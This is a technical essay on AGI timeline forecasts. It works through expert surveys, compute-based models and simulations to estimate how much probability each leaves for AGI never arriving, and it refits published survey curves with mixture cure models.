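A curve that assigns no probability to AGI never arriving can fit the expert figures. A lognormal curve that gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065 also gives 41% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, within about a point of the converted answers. It keeps rising after that, reaching 90% around 2135. A curve that stops rising in 2100 fits equally well and gives a 20% probability that AGI never arrives (own calculation). Asking about "whether" and "when" separately has therefore not removed the original ambiguity, though it now affects only a fifth of the probability.

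The vote is a further complication because panelists have to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. In the earlier case, the LEAP team asked panelists what percentage of the 2030 panel would describe AI progress as "rapid", then reported the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress. The forum post's author argues that even perfect reasoners would give different numbers for the two. The team corrected its wording. The AGI question is better because it concerns the probability of a majority, but it still has the problem of predicting other people's judgement.

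The effect is modest if future panelists judge well. Suppose a majority would recognise AGI 95% of the time if it existed by 2100, and would wrongly announce it 5% of the time if it didn't. An 80% chance of a majority then implies a probability P of AGI by 2100 such that

0.95P + 0.05(1 − P) = 0.8, so P = 83%.

If the panel would never miss AGI's arrival but would wrongly announce it 10% of the time, P is 78% (own calculation). Organisers like votes because they can settle them and pay forecasters for accuracy, but somebody would have to keep this panel going for more than 70 years.

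### Multiplying the group's medians

The 40% for 2050 is the product of two group medians. The median expert's total probability could be different. To find it, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median.

In a hypothetical panel of three, Julia gives AGI a 100% chance of arriving before 2100, Karim 80% and Lena 40%. Asked how likely AGI is by 2050 if it does arrive before 2100, they answer 90%, 50% and 30%, in some order. The group medians for the two questions are 80% and 50% whatever the order, but the median overall probability of AGI by 2050 depends on who gave which answer (own calculation).

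| Julia's conditional chance | Karim's | Lena's | Total chances by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 30% | 90%, 40%, 12% | 40% |
| 30% | 90% | 50% | 30%, 72%, 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 50%, 72%, 12% | 50% |

Differences of this kind could matter in LEAP, since Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals. But their effect is limited, because about half the experts must have given a conditional median of 2050 or later, which means their total probability of AGI by 2050 is at most 50%. The panel's median probability of AGI by 2050 can therefore hardly be above 50%, so its unconditional median date can't be much earlier than 2050.

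Averages have the same problem. In the first row of the table, the average total chance is 47%, but multiplying the average chance of arrival (73%) by the average conditional chance (57%) gives only 42% (own calculation). To get one conditional curve for the group, an analyst should weight each person's dates by the probability they give to AGI arriving. Lena thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive, so her dates should count for less than Julia's.

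### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already collected long-range AGI forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and revised their predictions over four months in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the results of two relevant questions, which only some participants answered.

The group estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. They also estimated the date of the first "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. The table gives the group medians, with the dates for 5% and 95% in brackets.

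| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Date of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |

The superforecasters' 2060 date is already unconditional, and it refers to a different milestone from their 75%. The two therefore can't be multiplied as in LEAP, with 75% as the chance that AGI arrives and 2060 as the median date if it does. That would give a 37.5% chance by 2060. A straight line between their answers about Bostrom gives 31% by 2060 and 50% around 2077 (own calculation).

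As with other questions that fix the probabilities and ask for dates, anyone who sees more than a 5% chance that AGI never arrives cannot give a 95% date. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered each part, so at least two people left something blank. Hadshar doesn't say which dates they omitted. If doubters skipped the 95% date, the published figure of 2120 excludes them, as Samotsvety's average did.

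The wording of the question made an even larger difference. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor or an equally profound transformation. Among those who took part in both, the tournament answers imply about a 43% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2070 that AGI exists (own calculation, by linear interpolation). This 30-point difference is larger than all the probability left for after 2100 or never.

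Some of the later answers were also inconsistent. The superforecasters' median chance of world output growing by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, so at least one of them must have given a lower figure for 2100 than for 2070.

Comparing the two surveys gives weak evidence that superforecasters have lasting doubts about whether AGI will arrive. In 2022, their median chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was 20.5%. In 2026, they gave LEAP's milestone about a 40% chance by 2047, yet the chance they left for after 2100 or never had fallen only from 25% to 20%. If they had sped up a lognormal version of their 2022 curve without changing its shape, that remainder would have been about 6% (own calculation). They may think that something could stop AGI however fast AI is improving. But LEAP uses a different milestone and a different judging body, which could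 also explain the gap.

### Questions that would isolate never

LEAP could learn much more about never-mass from one additional question: if AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, how likely is it to arrive later? With r for the answer, and ignoring the complication of the vote,

never-mass = (1 − 0.8) × (1 − r).

An answer of 90% would leave a never-mass of 2%, and an answer of 50% would leave 10%.

Another option is to have respondents divide 100% between "before 2100", "after 2100" and "never". Müller and Bostrom used this kind of format in their questionnaire when they asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity. Respondents gave a probability for each outcome, and the running total appeared in green if it came to 100% and in red if it didn't.

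Before asking how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI, they also told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", which sets no deadline. Giving the same instruction before asking when HLMI will arrive would have produced dates conditional on its arrival, and separately asking whether HLMI will ever exist would have produced π. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible could answer both questions, but an analyst should give their dates no weight.

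Respondents also need to know which obstacles to count. Samotsvety Forecasting stated that its earlier 73% chance of AGI by 2100 did not assume that no catastrophe would happen first. XPT's teams listed economic downturns, deliberate slowdowns and human extinction together as reasons for longer timelines, although extinction would prevent AGI rather than only delay it, as a downturn would. One team also raised the possibility that we live in a simulation where nobody can build AGI.

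LEAP's next wave asked about two of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. These estimates don't measure the chance that AGI never arrives, because research could resume after such a catastrophe and a government can lift a restriction. It would be more useful to ask how likely each obstacle is to prevent AGI permanently.

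Rewarding accurate answers is harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that prediction markets have to refund people's money when the condition in a conditional question isn't met. If the question were "if AGI ever arrives, will it arrive by 2050?", the market could never issue refunds, because nobody can establish that AGI will never arrive. A 2100 deadline would solve this, but the question would then no longer distinguish AGI arriving after 2100 from AGI never arriving.

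XPT scored its long-range questions with a different method, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Organisers could use it to score the probability a forecaster gives to "never" without waiting for an outcome. But a forecaster who has an unusual reason to think AGI is impossible, and expects nobody else to share it, would earn more by leaving that reason out of their forecast.

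## Compute-based models and ceilings on computing power

A compute-based model can produce a probability that AGI never arrives without asking anyone to estimate it directly. The modeller estimates how much computing power AGI requires and how much developers will be able to afford. If the affordable amount stops growing before it meets the requirement, AGI never arrives in the model. The probability of "never" therefore follows from assumptions about chips, budgets and algorithms, which readers can check and change.

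### Supply and requirement

Let C(t) be the most computing power that a developer can put into training one AI system by time t, counted in arithmetic operations. Let H(c) be the probability that c operations are enough for AGI. Then

F(t) = H(C(t)).

Modellers usually calculate C(t) by multiplying the budget of the largest training run, the number of operations a dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that does the same job with a tenth of the operations counts as a tenfold increase in computing power. Because the numbers are so large, it is easier to work with their logarithms, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

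Compute-based models combine a projection of how much computing power will be available over time with an estimate of how likely each amount is to be enough for AGI. If computing power grows without limit and some finite amount is certain to be enough, the forecast probability that AGI has arrived eventually reaches 100%. If computing power levels off at a ceiling, the forecast levels off at the probability that the ceiling amount is enough, and the remainder is the probability that AGI never arrives. A modeller can also allow for the possibility that no amount of computing power would be enough, which keeps the forecast below 100% even without a ceiling.

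The curve also has to reflect that AGI hasn't arrived yet. If developers have already used C₀ operations without getting AGI, the requirement must be higher than C₀. The modeller removes the probability below that level and rescales the rest:

F(t) = [H(C(t)) − H(C₀)] / [1 − H(C₀)].

This assumes that AGI arrives as soon as there is enough computing power. If engineers need ten years to learn how to use a given amount, the absence of AGI so far is evidence only about the amounts available ten years ago, so the formula removes too much.

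For a stylised case, suppose the requirement in log₁₀ operations follows a bell curve with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4, and the largest training run so far used 10²⁶. That is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so 6.7% of the original probability has to go. With a ceiling of 10³³, the probability that AGI ever arrives is

[Φ(0.25) − Φ(−1.5)] / [1 − Φ(−1.5)] = (0.599 − 0.067) / 0.933 = 57%.

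The dates in the table were calculated for this report, assuming that computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year and stops growing abruptly at the ceiling.

| Ceiling | AGI ever arrives | Unconditional median | Conditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.7 years | 12.7 years |
| 10³⁶ | 83% | 12.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 10³³ | 57% | 12.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 10³² | 46% | none | 7.4 years |

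A ceiling doesn't change the forecast for any date before developers reach it, so the first three rows have the same unconditional median. There is no median if the ceiling is below about 2 × 10³². If two forecasters disagreed only about where computing power stops, the one who assumed 10³² would publish "no median" and the one who assumed 10³³ would publish "12.7 years".

A lower ceiling makes the conditional median, the median arrival date assuming AGI does arrive, earlier. With a low ceiling, AGI arrives only if it requires little compute, and in those cases it arrives soon. A forecaster who reports only the conditional median will therefore seem to expect AGI sooner as they grow more doubtful that it will arrive at all.

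Slower growth in computing power delays AGI but doesn't change the probability that it eventually arrives. At a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, every median in the table doubles. A forecaster who is unsure about the ceiling can average the probabilities in the second column. Equal chances of ceilings at 10³⁶, 10³³ and 10³² give a 62% chance that AGI ever arrives (own calculation).

The requirement curve is close to a personal distribution for transformative AI given in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*. That distribution is centred on about 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude instead of four. With that narrower spread, the three ceilings give 91%, 62% and 49% (own calculation). Uncertainty about the ceiling matters more here than uncertainty about the spread.

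A real ceiling may also allow some slow growth. Suppose computing power reaches 10³³ after 14 years, and budgets then grow with the economy at 3% a year. That adds one order of magnitude every 78 years. The probability that AGI has arrived is 57% after 14 years, 83% after 248 years and 90% after about 350, and it eventually reaches 100% (own calculation). For the rest of this century, such a ceiling is hard to distinguish from one that allows no growth.

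### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind estimates when developers will be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, derives the computing power required from six hypotheses, each tying it to something in biology. When Cotra released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

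Three of the hypotheses concern neural networks about as powerful as the human brain. For these, Cotra multiplies

(operations per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per sample) × (number of samples).

A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second, and she estimates that the model performs around 10¹⁶ operations in that time. The length of a sample, which she calls the effective horizon, is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. She expects the network to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or adjustable values, and the number of samples grows with the number of parameters. If the network needs about one sample per parameter and each sample lasts about 30 subjective seconds, training requires 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or roughly 10³², operations (own calculation).

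The horizon is her biggest source of uncertainty. Samples that last a few seconds may be enough for learning to write passable English, whereas abilities that natural selection shaped over generations might need samples that last years. She therefore splits the neural network hypothesis into short, medium and long horizons.

The other anchors are the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, and the computation needed to train a brain-sized model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The fourth column shows each median divided by the largest efficiency gain the model allows by 2100 (own calculation). That gain ranges from two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to five for evolution.

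| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | After the largest efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 10³⁰ |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 10³³ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ |
| All of them too low | 10% | | |

(The spreadsheet behind the model has the weights for short and long horizons the other way round, at 20% and 15%.)

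The last row is the closest the model comes to an explicit "never". It covers the possibility that the requirement is far greater than any of the six anchors suggests, though not necessarily infinite.

On the supply side, Epoch AI lists two more limits. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, but the improvement levels off after six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. If spending starts at the model's assumed $1 billion in 2025, and the US economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches that limit in about 2042. By 2100, 1% of GDP would be $2.2 trillion, enough to buy about 2 × 10³⁶ operations at the model's maximum of 10²⁴ operations per dollar (own calculation).

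Only evolution, of the six anchors, has a median requirement close to the supply in 2100. The model's best-guess probability is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, which leaves 22% for later or never. If the 10% reserve is still intact in 2100, the anchors account for the other 12 points. In one version of the spreadsheet, the reserve shrinks to 3% by then, which would leave 19 points to the anchors. Evolution can account for at most 10 of those points, so the rest must come from the upper tails of the other anchors.

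The model stops in 2100 and doesn't estimate the probability that AGI never arrives, but its assumptions suggest a range. If the economy stopped growing in 2100, computing power would have a firm ceiling and that probability would be the whole 22%. If growth continued at 3% forever, every anchor would eventually become affordable, and only the reserve could count toward that probability (own calculation). Where the probability falls in this range depends on economic growth after 2100, which has little to do with AI.

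Cotra also distinguishes the date when the computing power becomes affordable from the date when transformative AI arrives. Hadshar quotes her as expecting the model to overestimate the probability in the very short term, when data, testing or regulation may cause delays, and to underestimate it around 2075, because by then researchers may well have found a completely different path. A ceiling blocks only the path the model describes, so the 22% is not her probability that transformative AI fails to arrive by 2100.

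The forecast also depends heavily on the model's inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra's conservative, best-guess and aggressive settings give a 2%, 18% and 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Her personal forecast has also changed. Convergence Analysis, a research group, reports her 2022 figures as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These rise by nearly four percentage points a year just before 2040 and by only one a year afterwards. One would expect such a slowdown if rapid growth in spending has to end around then.

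### The same model with slower inputs

XPT's participants also forecast the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. These resemble three of the model's inputs, so Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced those inputs with the superforecasters' answers and kept the requirement distribution. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

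| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | about 60% | about 2090 |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The difference comes mostly from spending, which doubles every 8.4 years in the median XPT forecast, and from the price of computation, which takes 4.1 years to halve. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting compute requirements to halve every 1.6 years. This makes little difference, because at that pace even the evolution anchor reaches its limit of five orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement by the early 2050s (own calculation).

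With the median XPT inputs, about 40% of the probability lies after 2100, nearly twice as much as with the original inputs. The superforecasters' answers don't imply a higher probability that AGI never arrives, because computing power is still growing in 2100. Spending that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches only $17 billion by then, less than a hundredth of the limit of 1% of GDP, and the price of computation is still falling. At the 2100 price, that spending buys about 4 × 10³³ operations, several hundred times fewer than in the original model.

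If the XPT trends continue, computing power reaches the original model's 2100 level in about 2160, and the probability of arrival should then be about the same 78%. Spending wouldn't hit its limit until around 2190 (own calculation). Both versions have the same requirement and limits, so they reach the same eventual probability, but the version with the superforecasters' inputs takes longer to reach it.

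The entry "after 2100" for the most conservative inputs could mean a late median or no median at all. A Metaculus median above the upper bound is ambiguous in the same way.

These dates deserve little weight, for two reasons. Hadshar notes that the XPT forecasts for the price of computation and the largest training run, made in 2022, had already proved inaccurate by 2023. The superforecasters would also probably reject the model, since their inputs produce a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly.

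### Epoch's Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI released in May 2023, keeps the formula F(t) = H(C(t)) but derives H from neural scaling laws instead of biology. These laws describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses them to bound the computing power that a transformative model needs. Users can adjust this requirement and the three components of supply: investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress.

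If the true computing requirement is probably lower than the upper bound, a curve that uses the bound as its estimate puts AGI too late and leaves too much probability for after 2100. The personal distribution centred on 10³² operations, mentioned above, already includes a downward correction of a few orders of magnitude for this reason.

Hadshar ran this model too, with Epoch's default inputs and with those inferred from XPT, and averaged five runs of each.

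| Inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 70% | 76% | 80% | 2036 |
| XPT experts | 49% | 65% | 74% | 2052 |
| XPT superforecasters | 38% | 53% | 66% | 2065 |

Spending growth again makes the largest difference. Epoch's default range is 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' is 6% to 11%. Epoch's defaults extrapolate historical trends, and its staff don't present the results as their overall view.

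The default curve gains only ten percentage points between 2050 and 2100. If H is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, as in the stylised case, each probability corresponds to a level of computing supply, measured in standard deviations of the requirement. On this measure, supply rises by 0.037 a year between 2036 and 2050, 0.009 a year between 2050 and 2070, and 0.0045 a year between 2070 and 2100, so its growth slows by a factor of eight from the first period to the last (own calculation).

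The curve after 2100 depends on whether the slowdown continues. If supply keeps growing at the last of these rates, the curve reaches 90% around 2200 and eventually 100%. If the rate keeps halving every 25 years, as it did between the last two periods, the curve levels off at about 83% and the never-mass is 17% (own calculation). Both continuations start from the same published numbers, but they are illustrations, since the model's actual requirement curve need not be bell-shaped.

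Three of about 50 runs of the Direct Approach gave a median of ">2100", and Hadshar left them out. After consulting Epoch's staff, she and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that these results were very likely a glitch. This seems right, because the other medians were many decades earlier and even the slowest inputs in the table give a 66% chance of AGI by 2100. But if a model put that chance near 50%, excluding medians of ">2100" would remove genuine results, all of them late.

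### Davidson's failed trials

One can also forecast AGI from little more than the fact that researchers have so far tried and failed to build it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that it hasn't produced AGI. He defines AGI as a program or set of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

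He starts with Laplace's rule of succession. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After f failures and no successes, the probability of success in the next year is 1/(f + 2). The probability that the following n years all fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

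(f + 1)/(f + 2) × (f + 2)/(f + 3) × … × (f + n)/(f + n + 1) = (f + 1)/(f + n + 1).

With 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of AGI in the coming year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The probability that AGI has still not arrived after another 1,000 years is 71/1,071, or 6.6% (own calculation). This curve is almost the same as the rule of thumb from the 2020 forecasting thread, and it is also a proper distribution, which means that AGI never arriving has zero probability. The yearly hazard would fall to about 0.1% after another 1,000 years without AGI, but it falls like 1/n, and the sum of such a series grows without limit.

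Davidson rejects Laplace's rule because it starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year. By this reasoning, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the people at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years. He lets the user choose the first-year chance instead, and looks for a sensible value in the history of ambitious technologies and other reference classes. He favors something between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With a first-year chance of 1/X and his preferred speed of updating, the probability that the next n years all fail becomes

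(X + f − 1) / (X + f + n − 1).

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. All of these curves reach 100%, however small the first-year chance.

To allow for "never", he adds a separate hypothesis that AGI is impossible. He gives it an initial weight of 10% in his central and high-end estimates and 20% in the low-end one. These weights don't yet account for the years that have passed without AGI, and every such year raises the weight on impossibility. The table shows the effect of 70 such years, starting from 10% in every case (own calculation).

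| First-year chance | Median if AGI is possible | Not arrived after 1,000 more years, if possible | Weight on impossible today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 71 years | 7% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 169 years | 14% | 16% |
| 1 in 300 | 369 years | 27% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,069 years | 52% | 11% |

Under Laplace's rule, the 10% weight on impossibility rises to 89%, because the rule gives early AGI a high probability. It gives 70 failures in a row a probability of only 1 in 71, whereas they would be certain if AGI were impossible. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 70 failures would be likely even if AGI were possible, so the weight barely changes. The lack of AGI so far therefore supports "never" more strongly for someone who expected AGI soon.

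With a starting probability of 1 in 300, the 12% weight on impossibility moves the unconditional median from 369 years away to 486. Under Laplace's rule, the forecast no longer has a median because AGI has only an 11% chance of ever arriving (own calculation).

Davidson combines trials measured in calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, rather than using a single row of this kind, and reweights them by how well each predicted the failure to build AGI so far. His central estimates are 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). That leaves an 80% chance of no AGI by 2100. If the weight on impossibility ended up near the 12% in the table, about 12 of those 80 points would be the chance that AGI never arrives, and the other 68 would be the chance that it arrives after 2100.

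If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power that goes into the largest AI system, the trials end once that amount stops growing. The total hazard is then finite, so the probability of AGI again stays below 100%, even for someone who is sure that AGI is possible. If trials are instead measured in researcher-years, they continue even when the number of researchers stays constant, because the accumulated work still grows. Each further 1% takes longer than the one before, but the trials never stop, and the probability of AGI still reaches 100%.

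### Simulations that miss the milestone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, simulates AI progress many times with different inputs. The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's update for the second quarter of 2026, the authors estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive in three ways: from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Each author then decides how much weight to give each estimate.

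A simple version of the speed-up method assumes exponential growth, so its forecast depends little on the exact threshold and heavily on whether the speed-up plateaus before reaching it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain over unaided work (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds less than four months (own calculation). But if the speed-up levelled off at 15 times, the milestone would never arrive.

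The full model includes a plateau but assumes that it lies above the level needed to automate all coding tasks. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with an upper limit above 100%, because a limit of exactly 100% would always leave some tasks for humans, which the paper describes as unrealistic. The paper also raises the opposite possibility in its criticism of the task-length method, where it notes that perhaps no finite task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, which would make the requirement infinite.

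Some runs of a simulation may end without reaching the milestone, and the programmer has to decide how to count them. Suppose 150 of 1,000 runs don't reach it. If the program treats those runs as later than every date, there is no 90th percentile, because only 85% of runs reach the milestone. If it drops them, the published 90th percentile is the date by which 90% of the other 850 runs have reached it, or 76.5% of all runs (own calculation). The first rule gives unconditional dates and the second gives dates conditional on arrival, but a chart looks the same under either rule. Recording the missed runs at the simulation's last date would be worse, because it would count them as reaching the milestone on that date.

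Brendan Halstead, another co-author, adjusts his results so that fewer runs stall before his next milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks the model ignores things that would speed up progress towards it, such as the automation of hardware research, so he limits the time between the two milestones. Each run is equally likely to get a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit. Of the runs that would have reached the first milestone but never the second, three in four now reach the second within ten years of the first. If 8% of runs had stalled between the milestones, only 2% would still do so (own calculation).

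He adjusts the Automated Coder forecast in the other direction. The model gives a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowers these to 60% and 80% because they feel too confident. Multiplying the model's curve by 0.87 would give close to the same numbers (own calculation), and is equivalent to a mixture cure model with a 13% probability that the Automated Coder never arrives. He doesn't describe his adjustment that way, and mentions unknown problems that should move the median later. A longer tail of late arrivals would fit the two numbers just as well.

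All of these dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The authors say they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had been making the assumption while their documentation implied the opposite. The assumption excludes government action to slow AI down, so any probability the curves give to the milestone never being reached can come only from technical obstacles. A reader who wants the total probability has to account for government action separately. If there is a 10% chance that governments stop AI development before the milestone and never let it resume, Halstead's 80% by January 2035 becomes 72% (own calculation).

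## Refitting the published survey curves with room for never

Halstead's two figures for the Automated Coder are too few to distinguish a chance that it never arrives from a long tail of late arrival dates, because a mixture cure model has at least three unknowns, which are π and two parameters for the shape of G. ESPAI's 2023 curves provide three points each, since Adamczewski reran the team's original method and marked the years in which the mean curves reach 20%, 50% and 80%.

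| Probability reached | HLMI | Wait from 2023 | FAOL | Wait from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 8 years | 2051 | 28 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 24 years | 2110 | 87 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 87 years | 2843 | 820 years |

The waits start in 2023 because respondents answered in October of that year and because Grace and colleagues also count from 2023, describing their 50% dates of 2047 and 2116 as 24 and 93 years off. Their FAOL date of 2116 is six years later than Adamczewski's 2110. The refits below use 2110 because it comes from the same run as the 20% and 80% dates.

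The ESPAI team averaged gamma curves, which always rise to 100% eventually, so the published curve leaves no probability for never. A refit keeps the three points and replaces the rest of the curve. Its interpretation depends on what respondents meant by their percentages. They may have meant total probabilities, with any chance of never included in the part they left unassigned (the inclusive reading). They may instead have assumed eventual arrival and answered only about timing, in which case the published curve is conditional on arrival and every probability on it is too high as a total probability.

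### If the curve already includes never

A lognormal curve fitted to the 20% and 50% points of each survey curve overshoots the 80% point. It gives HLMI an 84% chance by 2110 and FAOL a 95% chance by 2843, while the survey gives 80% in both cases (own calculation). Both survey curves flatten more than a lognormal curve through those two points can, and a mixture cure model can fit this flattening because its curve can level off below 100%.

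The log-logistic curve makes the simplest worked example, because it needs only logarithms. Its formula is

G(t) = 1 / (1 + (m/t)ˢ),

where m is the median of G and s sets how steeply the curve climbs. It follows that G/(1 − G) = (t/m)ˢ. Replacing G with p/π, where p is the total probability reached at time t, and taking logarithms gives

ln[p/(π − p)] = s × (ln t − ln m).

The three FAOL points turn this into three equations:

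ln[0.2/(π − 0.2)] = s × (ln 28 − ln m)

ln[0.5/(π − 0.5)] = s × (ln 87 − ln m)

ln[0.8/(π − 0.8)] = s × (ln 820 − ln m).

Subtracting each equation from the next removes m, and dividing one difference by the other removes s. Only π is left on one side, and the other side is a known number:

{ln[0.8/(π − 0.8)] − ln[0.5/(π − 0.5)]} / {ln[0.5/(π − 0.5)] − ln[0.2/(π − 0.2)]} = (ln 820 − ln 87) / (ln 87 − ln 28) = 1.98.

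The left side equals 1 when π = 1, 1.26 when π = 0.9, 1.57 when π = 0.85 and 2.06 when π = 0.82. It reaches 1.98 at π = 0.823, so the never-mass is 17.7%. The other two unknowns follow:

s = [ln(0.5/0.323) − ln(0.2/0.623)] / (ln 87 − ln 28) = 1.573/1.134 = 1.39

ln m = ln 87 − ln(0.5/0.323)/1.39 = 4.15, so m = 63.5 years.

As a check, G(820) is 0.972, and 0.823 × 0.972 = 0.80, as it should. If full automation arrives at all, its median date is therefore 2086 (own calculation).

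For a lognormal G, Φ⁻¹(p/π) replaces ln[p/(π − p)], where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a Weibull curve, G(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), the replacement is ln[−ln(1 − p/π)]. The rest of the method is the same, and the table gives all the results (own calculation).

| Shape of G | HLMI never-mass | HLMI conditional median | FAOL never-mass | FAOL conditional median |
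|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 9% | 2044 | 19% | 2085 |
| Log-logistic | 8% | 2044 | 18% | 2086 |
| Weibull | 18% | 2041 | 20% | 2086 |

The unconditional medians stay at 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for FAOL, since every refitted curve passes through the 50% point. The conditional medians are earlier, because they fall where total probability reaches half of π. For FAOL with a lognormal G, that is 40.5%, which the curve reaches about 25 years before 50%. So the headline dates are correct on the inclusive reading, and the survey could also report that the median for HLMI, if it ever arrives, is a few years before 2047.

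The FAOL estimates agree mainly because they have little room to differ. The survey curve reaches only 80% after 820 years, in 2843, so the probability of never can't exceed 20%. By then the curve is rising so slowly that it leaves little probability for later dates. The lognormal version puts one percentage point after 2843, the log-logistic version about two, and the Weibull version roughly one chance in 80,000.

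The HLMI curve is still climbing in 2110, with 20 percentage points of probability remaining, and the three versions divide that remainder very differently. The lognormal version assigns 11 points to arrival after 2110 and 9 to never, while the log-logistic version assigns 12 and 8. The Weibull version assigns only about 2 points to late arrival and 18 to never (own calculation).

The Weibull fit assigns such a high probability to never because a Weibull curve climbs relatively quickly above 50%. With no probability assigned to never, lognormal and log-logistic curves take as long to climb from 50% to 80% as from 20% to 50%, measured on a logarithmic time scale. A Weibull curve takes only 0.74 times as long. The ratio for the HLMI points is 1.17, so a Weibull curve has to be flattened more than the other two to fit them, and only a higher probability of never can flatten it.

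### How far the 10% dates help

Grace and colleagues also give 10% dates, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, which none of the fits used. For HLMI, all three cure models reach 10% between early 2027 and mid-2027 or shortly after, so the published date doesn't help distinguish them. For FAOL, the lognormal model reaches 10% in 2039, the log-logistic in 2038 and the Weibull in 2037 (own calculation).

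This slightly favors the Weibull version. The published 10% date comes from the run with a median of 2116, and the difference between the runs could account for a gap of a year or two. An early date also tests only the start of G, while the never-mass depends on the shape of G at its late end.

Small changes in the inputs matter more for HLMI than for FAOL. With 2024 as year zero, the lognormal never-mass for HLMI falls from 9% to 7%, while FAOL's stays at 19%. The 20% date for HLMI is only eight years away, so even rounding dates to whole years has an effect. The never-mass would be 6.5% if the true wait were 7.5 years and 11.4% if it were 8.5 years. Replacing FAOL's 2110 with 2116 lowers its lognormal estimate only to 18.4% (own calculation).

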